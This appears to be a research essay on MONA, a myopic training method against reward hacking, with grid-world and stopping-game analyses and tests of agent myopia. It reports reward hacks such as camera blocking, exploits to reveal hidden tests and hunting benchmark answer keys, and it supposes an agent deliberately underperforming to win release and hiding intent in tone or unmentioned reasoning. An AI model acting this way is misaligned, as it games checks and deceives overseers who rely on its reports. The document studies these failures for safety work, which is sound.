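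Camera Dropbox is a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But the agent can hack the task by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. If the intended route takes five steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.95 points for the first and 1.80 for the second, so an agent trained on reward from the whole episode learns the hack. The MONA agent delivered one box when its approval was based on a policy that delivers one box.

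With a lot of noise added to the approval in this task, the agent needed credit for several later steps to perform well, but crediting more steps also made the hack more likely. In another experiment, an agent that initially always hacked learned to deliver one box instead when trained with MONA.

### The cost in performance

MONA agents usually earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, since MONA does not maximise total reward. This is an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in the coding task, but a loss when the reward is right. In a 2016 game of Go, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given such a move low approval.

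A commenter on the blog post worried that agents would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. The team replied that the overseer sees the history of the task, so it could approve a correction after a wrong click. The coding and loan experiments partly support this reply, because the MONA agents improved on the true measure of success during training, though both tasks have only two steps.

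Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance. The case for trying it is stronger now. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that hacks now involve more steps. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. MONA should not reinforce this kind of early action unless the overseer approves of it.

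### The 2026 reproduction

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with learned ones. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
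| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, not from new training runs. The agent in the third row did neither in about 88% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of the new configurations had only one run.

Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The zero in the third row is therefore weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task properly, or one that hacks.

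MONA seems to have had no larger follow-ups. Its core team has moved on to other work and, in the comments on its post, invited others to continue. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the ways to address deception by AI agents.

### A myopically trained agent that plays like a planner

As shown earlier, an agent that maximises only an immediate score plays the ten-offer game perfectly if its supervisor scores declining at the continuation value. MONA produces such an agent when approval for declining equals the continuation value and accepting gets no approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent plays optimally in any task when approval equals the value of continuing under the best policy.

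A tester who knew only the agent's choices would estimate a lookahead of nine offers. This estimate describes the agent's behaviour correctly, since all nine later offers affect the threshold, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that training rewarded the agent for later results.

This can happen even if the overseer isn't a perfect planner. The next table, an original calculation, shows the thresholds an agent learns from different kinds of approval.

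| Approval for declining | 9 offers to come | 5 | 3 | 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Value of the next two offers, or of the last one when only one is left | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.808 |
| What an overseer who looks one offer ahead would earn from the remaining offers | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.851 |
| Full continuation value | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.861 |

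The overseer in the third row plays badly, accepting anything above 0.5 until the last offer and averaging 0.750. But it bases its approval of waiting on what its own play has usually earned. The agent trained on this approval averages 0.851, close to a full planner's average. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent trained on this kind of approval does at least as well as the policy on which the approval is based.

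A tester who looked only at this agent's first threshold, 0.749, would estimate that it looks about four offers ahead, even though the overseer looks one offer ahead and the training credits one step at a time.

### Finding the difference with a faulty reward

Ordinary training and MONA can produce the same thresholds in Moser's game because the reward is correct and the overseer understands the game. Their results differ when the game has a fault the overseer doesn't know about.

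Suppose a bug records the tenth offer as 1, whatever its real value. An agent with ordinary training should learn to always decline the first nine offers, because this earns 1 instead of 0.861. The MONA agent keeps its old thresholds, since the overseer's approval for waiting hasn't changed. It therefore reaches the tenth offer, and benefits from the bug, in only about 6% of games.

MONA loses this protection if approval depends on real results. Suppose the overseer calculates approval by letting a fixed copy of the earlier agent finish each game. With one offer left, the bug raises approval for waiting from 0.5 to 1. With two left, it raises approval from 0.625 to 0.875, because the copy takes the ninth offer if it is above 0.5 and otherwise waits and gets the faulty 1. The new agent then learns to wait for the bug, although it still maximises one step at a time.

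Farquhar and colleagues observed something similar in the loan task. When they based approval on the decisions of a fixed model, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to take nationality into account.

Developers can also retrain a copy of the agent without giving approval for waiting. A copy trained with MONA would accept any first offer, while one with ordinary training would still learn to wait. Retraining tests the training procedure, whereas a stopping test of the finished agent tests only the result of that procedure.

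### Poor play by an agent with long-term aims

An agent that stops too early may still care about the future. It may have long-term aims but miscalculate its thresholds, accept the first decent option out of habit, or play badly on purpose.

Suppose an agent wants its developers to release it and believes that they will release only agents that look myopic. If it accepts any offer above 0.5 in the ten-offer game, it averages 0.750 instead of 0.861, so it loses about 11 points over 100 games. If playing this way raises its chance of release by ten percentage points, the loss is worthwhile when the agent values release at more than about 110 points. This reasoning takes a great deal of foresight, but the agent's thresholds are the same as those of an agent that looks one offer ahead.

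A tester can identify some innocent causes of poor play. If the agent plays well once it has a calculator, the problem was probably arithmetic. If it accepts an offer of 45 when declining would guarantee 50, it has a bias toward accepting. But an agent that underperforms deliberately can imitate either pattern, so these checks can't rule out deliberate underperformance.

Such an agent would also have to recognise the test, and this is becoming more plausible. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers online. Anthropic, its developer, found two successful attempts to recover the answer key and sixteen failed ones. The model was trying to raise its score, but an agent trying to hide what it can do would also need to recognise the test.

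### Whether short lookahead will last

If an agent is short-sighted because it plans poorly, developers should not rely on that short-sightedness to keep later versions safe. Better training, more reasoning or a new tool may extend its lookahead. The shopping agent described earlier did far better after changes only to its tools and instructions.

A test of a weak program can also miss an incentive that is already present. In the simulated news service mentioned earlier, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best-performing programs increased changes in users' interests only once the programs' accuracy exceeded 60%. At low accuracy, selection reduced those changes.

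More capable models don't always hack more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they hacked less. Even a model that rarely hacks could carry out a longer and more damaging plan when it does.

MONA limits foresight even in a capable agent, which may know how to carry out a long hack but still get no credit for starting it. This limit is more likely to last than one that depends on the agent being weak, but only while developers use MONA. A later round of ordinary reinforcement learning would restore the incentive to start such hacks. A more capable agent can also do more within a single step, so developers may have to make the steps smaller.

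The agent's aims may not match its training signal either. Farquhar and colleagues warn in their blog post that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future selves to them. MONA doesn't reward this, but doesn't guarantee it won't happen. A plan that looks good to the overseer at every step could also be a hack by chance.

### What a stopping result supports

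The next table applies these points to the versions of myopia distinguished earlier. We assume the tester has already dealt with recall, impatience and the other complications of the task.

| Version of myopia | Agent plays like a full planner | Agent stops much too early |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step myopia | Evidence against it, unless training rewarded waiting immediately | Evidence for it only if the agent accepts any first offer, however low |
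| Per-episode myopia | No evidence | No evidence |
| Myopic training signal | No evidence, since ordinary training and MONA can give the same thresholds | Very weak evidence for it, since ordinary training can also fail |
| Myopic reasoning | Some evidence against it, unless the agent learned the thresholds by heart | Weak evidence for it |
| Goal limited to the next action | No evidence | No evidence |

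A developer who wants to claim that an agent is safe because it is myopic therefore needs evidence from outside the stopping task.

An auditor should use the training record to check whether credit could pass between steps or episodes, how the overseer produced its approval, and whether the agent had any other kind of training. The record should include any selection between whole agents, which can undo myopic training, as in the cooperation experiment described earlier.

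Reading the code may not be enough to tell whether a training procedure rewards long-term effects, because such rewards are easy to overlook. Krueger and colleagues propose running the procedure on a game so simple that an agent will almost certainly pursue any incentive the procedure reveals. In one of their games, a program predicts two random numbers. Guessing too high on one loses accuracy now but makes the other easier to predict later. If programs learn to guess too high, the procedure rewards long-term effects that its designers meant to exclude. Developers could run this check before they train a large model.

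The two-episode task described earlier gives evidence about per-episode myopia, which an ordinary stopping task does not. Developers should repeat the two-episode task after each major improvement in the model or its tools.

Written reasoning can reveal a long-term plan, but the absence of one in the reasoning is weak evidence that the agent has none. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusional idea, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. The trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A learned stopping threshold is probably just as simple, so an agent could decline an offer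 for the sake of a later episode without mentioning that episode.

A model may also fail to mention a strategy when nobody has trained it to hide anything. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality through tone, probably because the original model tended to avoid the subject.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest a way around this problem. They let a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to increase the first model's reward, without changing its weights. When the resulting instructions led to frequent hacking, they described the hack more reliably than the reasoning of conventionally trained models did. In most runs the second model was told to look for hacks, but the advantage seems to remain when it isn't.

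Developers could use the same method on an environment before training a stopping agent in it. If the best instructions include declining good offers in order to improve the next episode, the environment rewards long-term behaviour. Developers would then know to look for that behaviour in the trained agent, even if the agent never mentions it in its reasoning.
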